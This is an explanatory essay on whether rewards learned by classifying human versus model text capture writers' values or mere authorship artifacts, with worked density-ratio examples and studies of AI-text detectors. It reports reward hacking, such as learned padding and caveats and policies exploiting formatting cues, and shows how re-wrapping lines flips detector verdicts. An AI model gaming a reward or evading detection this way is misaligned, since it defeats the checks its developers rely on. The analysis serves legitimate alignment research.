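# Does a reward learned by telling human from model text encode values or authorship artifacts?

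## Rewards built by telling human text from model text

A discriminator reward trains a language model without human ratings. Developers collect example responses, train a classifier to tell them from the model's responses, and reward the model for responses that the classifier labels as examples. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, built an early version for chatbots. Given two lines of dialogue, their chatbot generated the next one. A second network took the exchange as input and estimated the probability that a person had written it, which served as the chatbot's reward.

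On 200 inputs, crowd workers preferred the new chatbot's reply 62% of the time and an earlier system's 18% of the time, with ties making up the rest. But a classifier could tell the new chatbot's replies from human ones more easily than it could those of an ordinary chatbot that picked its words by random sampling. Li and colleagues trained this classifier separately, purely for evaluation, and its error rate would reach 50% if machine replies were indistinguishable from human ones. Its error rate was 9.8% for the new chatbot and 37.2% for the ordinary one, although the ordinary chatbot's replies were sometimes incoherent or ungrammatical, including one that begins "objects pick objects up objects objects".

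Text can pass for human without being good. A classifier that separates people's answers from a chatbot's may have learned what people want from an answer or just how people type. "Values" here means what the writers of the examples were trying to achieve and would endorse in a response. An authorship artifact is a feature, such as a punctuation habit, that reveals who or what produced a text but has no bearing on its quality.

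### From predicting text to reinforcement learning

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy.

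A base model has learned only to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe three stages of post-training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations, which are examples of how the model should respond. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on about 13,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 to predict the demonstrations token by token. Next, contractors ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output a contractor would prefer. In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely.

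Without a brake, reinforcement learning tends to find responses that score well for reasons nobody intended, which is known as reward hacking. The usual brake is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, often the SFT model. The policy π then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. A discriminator reward leaves all this machinery in place and takes over the job of the reward model.

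### The adversarial loop

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, give a current version of the procedure:

1. The policy writes responses to prompts that already have demonstrations.
2. The discriminator trains on both piles, with label 1 for demonstrations and 0 for the policy's responses. Its output D is its estimate of the probability that a response is a demonstration, and training maximises the average of log D over demonstrations plus the average of log(1 − D) over the policy's responses.
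3. Each response earns a reward of log D, which is near zero for a response that looks like a demonstration and strongly negative for one that does not.
4. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards the better-rewarded responses, subject to the KL penalty.
5. The changed policy writes new responses, and the discriminator trains again with those included.

Continually updating the discriminator like this is called co-training. Without it, the reward keeps favouring cues that separated the demonstrations from the original policy but may no longer separate them from the current one. Li and colleagues used D itself as the reward, while *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses log D − log(1 − D). Both rise with D, so for a given discriminator they rank responses in the same order and differ only in how strongly training favours the higher-ranked ones.

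The demonstrations can also come from a model. Wiliński and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to write for an adult or for a child, then trained much smaller models to match its text. In such cases, "human versus model" is shorthand for one source of text versus another.

The loop can break down when the discriminator's score is the only training signal. Li and colleagues found that their chatbot's predictions then deteriorated sharply after a few hours. They explain that once the policy gets worse for a few batches, the discriminator gives all its replies low scores. Those scores mark the replies as bad without showing what a good one looks like, and random sampling almost never produces one. Li and colleagues stabilised training by alternating it with ordinary prediction of the human replies. A single score per reply also doesn't distinguish its good words from its bad ones. In their example,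 a person answers "what's your name" with "I am John" and the chatbot answers "I don't know". The low score counts against "I" as much as against the rest, though "I" was a good start.

### Where the method comes from

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the contest between two networks in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, working mainly with images. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In theory, the contest ends when the generator's output matches the real data and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for everything.

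Inferring a reward from behaviour is an older idea from the study of control and decision-making. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost function (a reward with its sign flipped) under which the expert's behaviour is the best available. Researchers have used it to predict what taxi drivers will do and to plan the footsteps of four-legged robots. This history makes a discriminator reward seem to reveal what the demonstrators wanted. But when Ho and Ermon (2016) combined inverse reinforcement learning with adversarial training in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, they questioned the need to recover a cost function if the goal is to act like the expert. They trained the policy directly against a discriminator, which they interpret as a "local cost function" that guides the current policy towards expert-like behaviour. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, the discriminator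 gives the same output for every input, so the expert's aims can't be recovered from it.

On the harder simulated physics tasks, Ho and Ermon's policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. Success was easy to check because those tasks have a known true cost function, which open-ended writing lacks.

Text also posed a technical problem. A discriminator's feedback can lead an image generator to make a pixel slightly lighter, but usually no word is a slightly adjusted version of another. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by treating the generator as a reinforcement learning policy and the discriminator's score for the finished sequence as its reward. The 2017 chatbot used the same approach.

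Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Language GANs Falling Short* that many early papers had measured the quality of single samples and ignored lost diversity. On one synthetic benchmark, where lower is better, SeqGAN had scored 8.74, against 9.40 for a model with ordinary likelihood training. Lowering the ordinary model's sampling temperature to 0.4, which makes it favour its most likely words, improved its score to 5.50. Across the whole range of temperatures, the ordinary models gave the better trade-off between quality and diversity, even though the team had run six times as many tuning trials for its own adversarial model.

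Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) revisited the question with large pretrained models. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they tested Ho and Ermon's method and a non-adversarial relative on Google's T5 and PaLM 2. Task performance matched or exceeded that of ordinary fine-tuning, and the responses were more varied. These results support discriminators less strongly than they seem to, because the adversarial runs had to start from already fine-tuned models and use extra loss terms, and the non-adversarial method could deliver the key improvements without a discriminator.

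### Why anyone wants such a reward

Preference labels are a nuisance to collect. Sun and van der Schaar object that they are noisy and expensive, that turning rankings into scores takes assumptions which may not hold, and that private data often cannot go to outside annotators. Demonstrations, by contrast, may already exist, for example as conversations between customers and expert support staff. (They also warn that a classifier trained on them may learn where a response came from and little about its merit.)

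For some tasks, the labels can be replaced by a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. But Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Right in the Right Way* that a verifier leaves out a lot. A bug fix that replaces an entire function with unrecognisable code may pass every unit test and still be of little use to the programmer. Other tasks, such as writing a short story, have no unit tests.

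SFT needs neither labels nor a verifier and uses the same demonstrations, but it trains the model only to continue the demonstrator's text. In use, the model continues its own text, so an early mistake leads to contexts unlike any in training, and more mistakes follow. Wulfmeier and colleagues cite this as a main reason to treat imitation as reinforcement learning, which accounts for how each token affects the rest of the response. The adversarial loop goes further by training on the policy's own text.

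### Three tests

Whether a given discriminator reward contains more than authorship artifacts is something one can check.

The same-author test checks whether the reward ranks two responses by the same author according to quality. Holding the author fixed removes most of the help that artifacts could give. Wiliński and colleagues ran such a test. Their discriminators scored a random demonstration above a random response from the model GPT-OSS-20B with probability 0.83 for adult readers and 0.91 for children (AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5). They then used the discriminators to pick the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B responses. A judge model preferred the pick to a random other candidate in 58.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. For adult readers alone the figure was 54.1%, with a confidence interval that includes 50%. The team considers the similarity of the 16 candidates a plausible reason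 for the small gain. However, the discriminators' inputs included helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model, so even this small gain may owe little to learning from authorship.

The surface-edit test changes only the form of a response and checks whether the score changes. Damani and colleagues caution that a discriminator reading raw text can rely on any statistical difference between the two sources, including verbosity, word choice and formatting conventions. A reward based on those differences would change when someone reflows the paragraphs or swaps in synonyms. Form is sometimes part of the substance, as when short sentences improve an answer for a child, so the test is fair only if the demonstrators would be indifferent to the edits.

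The outcome test is whether optimising the reward improves an independent measure of quality that was not used in training. A rise in the reward itself is not evidence of this, since reward hacking also produces one. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes an attempt to make a chatbot talk more like a person by having an off-the-shelf judge model classify each sentence as human or machine-written. This led to severe reward hacking, and the team then trained its own judge. In Damani and colleagues' work on bug fixing, a model trained on the discriminator's score alone learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but did not fix more bugs. They reason that if correctness had been easy to learn from the demonstrations, the discriminator would in effect have worked as a verifier. The 2017 chatbot did satisfy its human judges, so discriminator rewards do not always fail the outcome test.

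### Why "values" is a stronger claim than "quality"

In the bug fix example, style is how the fix looks, such as whether it changes three tokens or rewrites the function. The fix is correct if the program now does what it should, which unit tests can largely check. Its quality is how good it is as a bug fix, including its correctness and readability. The programmer's values are what they were trying to achieve with the fix and would stand by, perhaps a program that colleagues can maintain for years.

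A reward could track quality closely and still miss values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preferences about how good something is of its kind from all-things-considered preferences. A phishing email can be excellent of its kind, but a conscientious demonstrator would still refuse to write it. The paper also treats preferences as constructed from people's values, norms and reasons, so they are evidence about values but should not themselves become the target. Targeting values is appealing, according to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), because values are supposed to be what people really care about, whereas preferences depend on how people currently understand their options. That paper also acknowledges that values are hard to define in a way anyone can apply.

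Demonstrators also fall short of their own aims. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) observes that people's intentions may be faulty even when they express them clearly. What they write can be faulty too, because they misremember facts or stop before the job is done. These lapses are typical of human text, so a reward for passing as the demonstrator encourages them along with everything else in the text, while a reward that captured the demonstrators' values would not.

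Even training on explicit human ratings does not show that a reward encodes human values in general. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values". A discriminator has less information than their reward model had, because its labels record only which source a response came from. Passing all three tests would be good evidence that it tracks quality. Evidence about values would have to come from cases where what the demonstrators typically write differs from what they would endorse, and the reward favours what they would endorse.

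## What an ideal discriminator measures

With unlimited data and the ability to represent any function, a discriminator's output would depend only on how often each source produces each response. Write h(y|x) for the probability that a human demonstrator gives response y to prompt x, and p(y|x) for the policy's probability of giving the same response. In the discriminator's training objective, each possible response contributes

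h log D + p log(1 − D)

to the total. The slope of this expression in D is h/D − p/(1 − D), which is zero when

D* = h / (h + p).

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the best discriminator against any fixed generator. If people give some response three times as often as the policy does, D* for that response is 3/4. The log-odds take an even simpler form:

log(D* / (1 − D*)) = log(h / p).

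The fraction h/p is a density ratio, which is how much more probable a response is under one distribution than under the other. (The formula assumes equal numbers of examples from the two sources. An imbalance adds the same constant to every log-odds score.)

In this formula, the reward depends only on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency among people and its frequency under the policy, whatever the reason for the difference and whatever the response's merit. Anything that both sources do equally often cancels out, even if it is what the demonstrators care about most. If people and the policy both tell the truth in 95% of their answers, and truthfulness is unrelated to other features, then a true answer and a false one that are otherwise alike get the same reward.

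### An example with two features

Suppose that 80% of human answers and 60% of the model's answers are helpful. Suppose also that people have a formatting habit, such as typing straight quotation marks instead of curly ones, that appears in 98% of their answers and 2% of the model's. If the two features are independent for each author, there are four kinds of answer:

| Answer | Human frequency | Model frequency | D* | Log-odds |
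|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, with the habit | 0.784 | 0.012 | 0.985 | 4.18 |
| Unhelpful, with the habit | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.961 | 3.20 |
| Helpful, without the habit | 0.016 | 0.588 | 0.026 | −3.60 |
| Unhelpful, without the habit | 0.004 | 0.392 | 0.010 | −4.58 |

Because the two features are independent, their contributions to the log-odds add. Being helpful raises the log-odds by log(0.80/0.60) − log(0.20/0.40), or about 0.98. Having the habit raises them by log(0.98/0.02) − log(0.02/0.98), or about 7.78. An unhelpful answer in the human format therefore scores higher than a helpful answer in the model's format. This reward fails the surface-edit test, since changing the quotation marks affects it about eight times as much as changing whether the answer helps.

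If the reward is D or log D, helpfulness raises it by only about 0.02 for answers that already have the habit, because their D is already close to 1.

Now suppose the model improves until 90% of its answers are helpful, while people stay at 80%. The helpfulness gap becomes log(0.80/0.90) − log(0.20/0.10), or about −0.81. Helpful answers now receive a lower reward than unhelpful ones, because people give unhelpful answers 20% of the time and the model only 10%, which makes an unhelpful answer a sign of human authorship. So the same demonstrations produce a reward that tends to pass the same-author test against a weaker model and fail it against a stronger one.

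The demonstrators may well have wanted every answer to be helpful but managed it only 80% of the time. If so, the ideal discriminator's reward favours what they typically write over what they would endorse. It moves the policy's rate of helpful answers towards 80%, whether that rate starts above or below it.

The formatting habit doesn't permanently prevent the policy from learning helpfulness, however. With co-training, the reward for the habit shrinks as the policy adopts it and reaches zero once the habit appears in 98% of answers. The policy is still rewarded for closing any remaining difference in helpfulness. In theory, a complete training run produces a model that matches people in both helpfulness and quotation marks. A large gap in the reward also doesn't guarantee fast learning, because reinforcement learning can only reward the habit when the policy happens to produce it. If the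 policy produces it in 2% of answers, only about 15% of groups of eight sampled answers would contain it.

### The reward depends on the comparison text

Some discriminators train on pairs. Given two responses to the same prompt, one from each source, they learn to give the demonstration the higher score. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that this version also measures a density ratio. Their demonstrations come from a stronger model, GPT-5 Chat, which they call the teacher. The responses on the other side of each pair, the negatives, come from the smaller model in training. For any prompt x, the best possible score for a response y is

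log(teacher probability of y / probability of y among the negatives) + c(x).

The constant c(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it has no effect on which one wins.

The proof takes two responses at a time. The loss from comparing them depends only on the difference between their scores, and it is lowest only when that difference equals the difference between their log ratios. Scoring every response by its log ratio meets this condition for every pair, so it minimizes the total loss. The only other scores that do so are the log ratios with the same constant added to each.

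The theorem assumes a finite number of possible responses, no restriction on the scores, and a positive probability for every response under both distributions. The last assumption fails when only one source produces a particular artifact. For responses containing that artifact, the ratio is infinite or zero, and the ideal score is unbounded. The ideal discriminator also knows all these probabilities. Any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so a real discriminator has to estimate the ratio from features that many responses share.

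Ma and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a teacher that gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and a student with the opposite rates. The gap between the ideal scores for A and B is log 16, about 2.77. Their method draws some negatives from a store of the student's earlier responses. If half the negatives come from that store, and A and B are equally common in it, the gap drops to about 2.01. The teacher's behavior hasn't changed, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how strongly the teacher prefers A.

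### Against the current policy, the reward vanishes

In the co-training loop, the comparison text comes from the current policy, so the ideal log-odds reward is log(h/p) and changes whenever p changes. Its average over the policy's own responses is −KL(p ‖ h). Sun and van der Schaar derive this result, as do Damani and colleagues. The average reaches its maximum of zero when the policy writes exactly as people do, and every response then earns the same reward.

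Sun and van der Schaar also show that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the same divergence in the other direction, KL(h ‖ p). Both methods therefore target the human distribution, and an ideal discriminator adds no information about what people were trying to achieve. The methods differ when the policy can't match human text completely. SFT then tends to spread the policy over everything people write, while the log-odds reward tends to concentrate it on some of what they write. This may make responses more consistent, but it favours what is common in human text, which people would not necessarily endorse.

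As with Ho and Ermon's method, a discriminator saved at the end of successful training would therefore be a poor record of anyone's values. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that rewards learned this way also tend to lose the signal they gave earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch on the final reward.

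The usual KL penalty stops the policy slightly short of the human distribution. At equilibrium, the remaining reward is β/(1 + β) times the log ratio between the human distribution and the reference model, or about a thousandth of that ratio for β = 0.001.

### Against a fixed reference, it persists

If the comparison text always comes from the same reference model, the reward stays put, and there is a respectable argument for reading it as what the demonstrators wanted. Take an agent that maximises some reward R(x, y) minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model π_ref. Its best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by the reward:

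h(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log(h(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt.

If human text arose this way, an ideal discriminator trained to distinguish it from the reference model's text would recover what people were maximising, up to a constant that doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

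In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a setting where the assumption holds by design. Their "expert" was a language model trained with KL-penalised reinforcement learning on a known reward model. They then trained a new network, without access to that reward model, to pick the expert's response from a set that also contained responses from the model before reinforcement learning. Across five reward models, the new network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known reward, and both favoured the same response in about 84% to 88% of pairs. When the team trained fresh policies on the recovered rewards, a GPT-4 judge preferred the new policies' output to the expert's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, close to the 50% that would mean no difference.

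So telling one source from another can recover a real objective, but it is the objective that shaped the text, flaws included. In an experiment on reward models that favour long answers, Beigi and colleagues found 22 features of the recovered reward that they attribute to reward hacking, including redundant restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. The builders of the original reward model presumably did not value padding, but the expert had learned to produce it, so the recovered reward favoured it.

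### Habits and mistakes count as preferences

For any distribution of human text h, and any reference model π_ref that gives every response some probability, defining R as β log(h/π_ref) makes the equation fit exactly. The fit doesn't depend on how the text was produced, and people don't write by starting from a language model and adjusting it towards what they value. A good fit is therefore no evidence that R describes anyone's values.

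Reading R as values requires assuming that people write in a noisily optimal way, meaning that the probability of a response rises exponentially with how much they value it, exactly as in the formula. This assumption rules out systematic mistakes. Suppose that a certain typo appears in 2% of human answers and 0.01% of the reference model's. Answers with the typo then get an R about 5.3β higher than answers without it, even though 98% of human answers don't contain it and the people who made it would correct it if asked. In the earlier example, where the reference model helped 60% of the time, helpfulness raised R by only 0.98β.

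The learned value of helpfulness also depends on the reference model. Switching to a reference model that helps 90% of the time changes that value from 0.98β to −0.81β. The demonstrators may never have seen either model, and their preferences are the same in both cases, so at most one of the two results can describe what they want.

Economists have a similar theory, in which a person picks the option with the highest value after a random private shock is added to each. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that, under standard assumptions about the shocks, this theory predicts exactly the same behaviour as the version used in inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent is rewarded for keeping its choices varied. The economists' theory explains an odd choice as a passing taste and the other explains it as deliberate variety, but neither explains it as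 an error. That may be reasonable for someone choosing between job offers, but much less so for someone typing an answer in a hurry. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that real demonstrations are "noisy, sometimes suboptimal".

A model of human error could help, but it can't be learned from the text alone. Demonstrators who are helpful 80% of the time might want to help always but fail in a fifth of cases, or they might believe that a fifth of requests deserve an unhelpful answer. Both explanations predict the same answers, but which one is true affects how the assistant should behave. Choosing the simpler explanation may not settle the matter, judging by the title of a 2017 paper on the general problem, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the demonstrations,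 such as asking the writers which of their answers they would stand by.

### What adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Fu and colleagues introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) in an attempt to recover an expert's true reward from a discriminator. They worked on control problems, where an agent chooses actions that move it from state to state and collects reward along the way.

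In such problems, demonstrations can't show where along the way the reward arises. For any function Φ that gives each state a number, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the best behaviour unchanged, where γ is the discount on future rewards. This is because, after discounting, the amount added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithm of the agent's own action probabilities is always one of the rewards that explain its behaviour. Applied to writers, this gives the unhelpful explanation that people write what they do because they like writing it.

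AIRL builds this ambiguity into the discriminator. Its log-odds for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ must have the form

g(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − log π(a|s),

where π is the current policy. Training fits both g and Φ, in the hope that g ends up as the true reward and Φ absorbs the rest.

In one experiment, the demonstrations showed an agent reaching a target in a maze by going around a wall on the left. Fu and colleagues then moved the wall so that a new agent had to go around on the right. Rewards that could depend on the agent's actions encouraged the old route, which was now blocked. With a g that depended only on the agent's position, AIRL consistently got the new agent to the target. Similarly, a discriminator reward for text would need to capture the demonstrator's aim without also capturing the demonstrator's habits.

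The guarantee that g matches the true reward, up to a constant, rests on several conditions:

- The demonstrator behaves optimally, in the noisy sense described above.
- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- Each action leads to exactly one next state.
- The states are "decomposable". Two states are linked if a single state can lead directly to both, and chains of such links must connect all the states.
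- Training reaches its exact theoretical optimum.

Kang shows that each of the last four is needed. Decomposability has attracted the most scrutiny. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it a strong requirement and notes that a world of two states, each leading only to the other, fails it. Decomposability is also not enough by itself. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), a world with only one available action can satisfy it, although watching an agent there reveals nothing about its reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes other decomposable cases in which AIRL can't recover the reward, and proposes a different condition.

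Single responses to prompts don't meet the conditions. If the whole response counts as one action, the state is just the prompt, so a reward that depends only on the state gives every response to that prompt the same score.

The alternative is to treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Adding a token leads to exactly one next state, so the transitions are deterministic, as required. But decomposability fails, because every partial response has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token. Only responses that differ in just their last token are linked. "The sky is" and "The sky was" are linked through "The sky", but neither is linked to "A dog ran" or to a longer version of itself. One can therefore assign any rewards to unfinished responses and still make the discriminator's output perfect by choosing Φ token by token from the prompt onwards.

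This failure matters less for judging finished responses. If rewards are not discounted and Φ is zero at the end, the Φ terms cancel in the sum over the whole response, so the total reward is log h(y|x) plus a constant for each prompt, however it is divided among the tokens. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) derives the same kind of total for a language model's own token-level rewards. Treating the whole response as one action also leaves only a constant per prompt undetermined.

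For single responses, the ambiguity that AIRL was designed to remove is therefore minor. The serious ambiguity is whether the demonstrators' text reflects what they wanted, and AIRL assumes that it does. Fu and colleagues could safely assume this because they produced their demonstrations by training an agent on the true reward. When the demonstrators are human writers, AIRL still treats their typos as preferences.

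## Which features AI-text detectors rely on

An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a text. It learns from the same kind of labels as a discriminator, but no language model trains on its scores. An ideal discriminator would use every difference between human and machine text, but real classifiers learn some differences much more easily than others, and studies of detectors show which ones.

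### Classifying texts without reading the words

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested how well a classifier can distinguish human from machine-written scientific text without information about which words the text contains. They took ten collections of paper abstracts, introductions and peer reviews, each with a human part and a part that language models had written from a title or a prompt. For every text they computed 27 features, such as average sentence length, the share of distinct words, and the rates of punctuation marks, digits, capital letters, line breaks and runs of spaces. They then fitted a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features to estimate the log-odds that a text is machine-written.

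They scored the logistic regression by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Each class's F1 combines the share of its texts that the classifier identifies with the share of texts assigned to that class that belong there. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, random guessing scores about 0.5 and giving every text the same label scores 0.333. The logistic regression scored between 0.833 and 0.997. On the three collections of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, it scored at least 0.951, while the three standard detectors that Voznyuk and Grabovoy used as baselines scored at most 0.868.

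On the three collections of arXiv abstracts, the classifier relied mostly on four features: the rates of line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. These four alone reached an AUROC of 0.943 to 0.997. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave all the texts the same formatting, the full classifier's macro-F1 fell by 0.20 to 0.27 on these three collections and by at most 0.03 on the other seven.

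The formatting differed because of how the dataset builders gathered the texts. Human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line of 76 characters, which fits the old convention of 80-column text. The models' abstracts came from an API as unbroken blocks. In two of the arXiv collections, every human abstract contains a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts. In one of the two, from the SemEval-2024 detection contest, checking for a double space alone separates human from machine abstracts with 99% accuracy. The third collection, from the COLING 2025 contest, no longer has this gap, but 91% of its human abstracts still contain line breaks, compared with 26% of the machine ones.

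In GPABench2 and CHEAT, two other collections of abstracts, human and model text have nearly the same formatting (AUROC 0.52 to 0.55). A classifier that counts words and word pairs still separates them easily, scoring at least 0.99. Human and model text also differ in average word length.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore separate pipeline artifacts, which come from collecting or converting the texts, from real differences in style. They call the artifacts spurious and the style differences legitimate evidence of authorship. This distinction makes sense for a detector, but a reward needs a different one, because a tendency to use longer words that doesn't improve an abstract is still an authorship artifact, even though no data pipeline introduced it.

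### Testing whether detectors use the formatting

A cue can be present in the data without a given detector using it. To find out, Voznyuk and Grabovoy edited the formatting of machine-written texts and watched the detector's decisions. Their procedure is a careful version of the surface-edit test:

1. Measure the formatting of a collection's human texts, including the distribution of line lengths and the rates of double spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. Do the same for its machine texts. This gives a human profile and a machine profile.
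2. Take a machine text and strip its formatting, so that line breaks and runs of spaces become single spaces.
3. Impose the human profile on it. This is the format counterfactual, which shows the machine's words as they would look with human formatting. A program checks that all letters and digits are unchanged.
4. Impose the machine profile on the same text. This is the placebo edit. It disturbs the text in the same way but does not move it towards human formatting.
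5. Run the detector on every version.

The Artifact Reliance Score uses only the machine texts that the detector originally caught. It is the share of those texts that the counterfactual switches to a "human" verdict, minus the share that the placebo switches. For example, one detector caught 159 of 500 machine abstracts from the SemEval collection. The human-profile counterfactual reversed about 72 more of those 159 verdicts than the placebo did, for a score of 0.453.

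This score can overstate reliance, because the texts a weak detector catches may be the ones with the most machine-like formatting. Voznyuk and Grabovoy's main measure avoids this problem by using all 500 machine texts. It is the average drop in the detector's machine score under the counterfactual, again minus the drop under the placebo.

They applied both measures to three public detectors, none of which had trained on these collections. The first is a classifier released with HC3, a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers. The second is OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text. The third, RADAR, trained in a contest with a paraphrasing model, which makes it the closest of the three to a co-trained discriminator. The results for the three arXiv collections were:

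| Detector | Machine abstracts caught | Correct verdicts reversed, net of placebo | Average score drop, net of placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 32% to 44% | 42% to 58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| GPT-2 detector | 38% to 51% | 23% to 35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 23% to 33% | 5% to 18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

(The paper's abstract gives 20% to 27% as the share of reversed decisions, but in its results those figures are the HC3 detector's score drop.)

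In one collection of paper introductions, the formatting cue is the opposite of the usual one, with line breaks in 24% of the machine texts and none of the human texts. This makes the collection a good control, because a detector that treats line breaks as a sign of human authorship should be fooled more often by the machine profile than by the human one. Applying the machine profile reversed 41.8% of the HC3 detector's correct verdicts, compared with 7.9% for the human profile. On CHEAT, where human and machine texts have nearly the same formatting, the edit had no clear effect.

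If a developer used the HC3 detector's probability of human authorship as a reward, re-wrapping the lines of a machine-written arXiv abstract would raise that reward by an average of 0.20 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1, without changing a word. The opposite edit, giving human texts the machine profile, reversed at most 2% of correct verdicts for any of the three detectors. Line breaks therefore count as evidence of a human author far more than their absence counts against one. A policy would exploit this error because adding line breaks would raise its reward.

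RADAR's near-zero result is encouraging for co-training, but the evidence is weak. RADAR caught only about a quarter of the arXiv abstracts, so its scores on most of them had little room to fall. On one set of peer reviews, it caught 98% of the machine texts, and re-wrapping reversed none of those verdicts. But OpenAI's detector, which had no adversarial training, was almost as stable on the same reviews. Results from a single detector also can't show whether its stability came from adversarial training or some other part of its design.

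### Cues in the wording

Formatting is the easiest cue to isolate, but the prose itself contains many others. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, built a detector from a language model's internal activations. At each layer, they found the direction that best separates human from machine texts, then measured how closely a new text aligns with it. To see how much of this separation obvious cues could explain, they also trained a logistic regression on patterns that a simple text search can find, including em dashes, curly quotation marks, bold type, connectives like "Furthermore", casual hedges like "kinda" and stock words like "utilizing".

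These surface patterns alone reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on MIRAGE, a benchmark of texts that models wrote, polished or rewrote. They reached 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL, which includes paraphrased and deliberately garbled texts. The full detector scored 0.13 to 0.24 higher on MIRAGE and 0.09 to 0.12 higher on DetectRL.

That remaining gap is whatever the activations reveal that the list of patterns misses. Because the list misses a good deal of style, the gap does not measure substance. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva repeated the analysis with four language models and looked up the words that best matched each direction. "Endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing" appeared on the machine side for all four, while words like "anyway", "basically" and "really" were typical of the human side.

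Spelling seems to play a part too. The human side also included "analysed", "organise" and "licences", and the machine side "behaviors", "color" and "favorable". Some of DetectRL's human texts come from XSum, a collection of BBC news stories, so the detector may partly be telling British from American spelling. A reward that contained this cue would teach the policy to use British spellings such as "colour".

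A list of patterns contains only cues that somebody thought of in advance. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for cues inside trained detectors. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses another network's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable pattern. A language model described each feature from example texts. The team kept the features whose descriptions predicted well how strongly they would respond to other texts, and trained a simple classifier on those features.

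One of their datasets contains reviews of papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, with matching reviews by language models. These were among the most influential features:

| Feature | Human reviews with it | Machine reviews with it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asking for more information or clarification | 1,400 | 79,922 |
| The word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
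| Double colons after bold headings | 11 | 54,293 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence or after punctuation | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems", giving an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| "See", pointing the reader elsewhere | 42,744 | 755 |

The counts are for the internal features, which can be narrower than their descriptions. In an informal check, the team found about half of the descriptions they examined too broad. As a further test, they had a model rewrite texts to remove one feature at a time. For the peer-review detectors, the resulting score changes had a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.81 with the changes predicted from the features' estimated importance. On general text the correlation was weaker, at 0.36 to 0.62.

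Some of these features relate to a review's usefulness. A reviewer may use "see" to point authors to a paper they overlooked, and a request for clarification may expose a gap in an argument. But the detector responds to the wording, whether or not the reference is relevant. Used as a reward, it would favour reviews containing "see" and penalise those containing requests for clarification.

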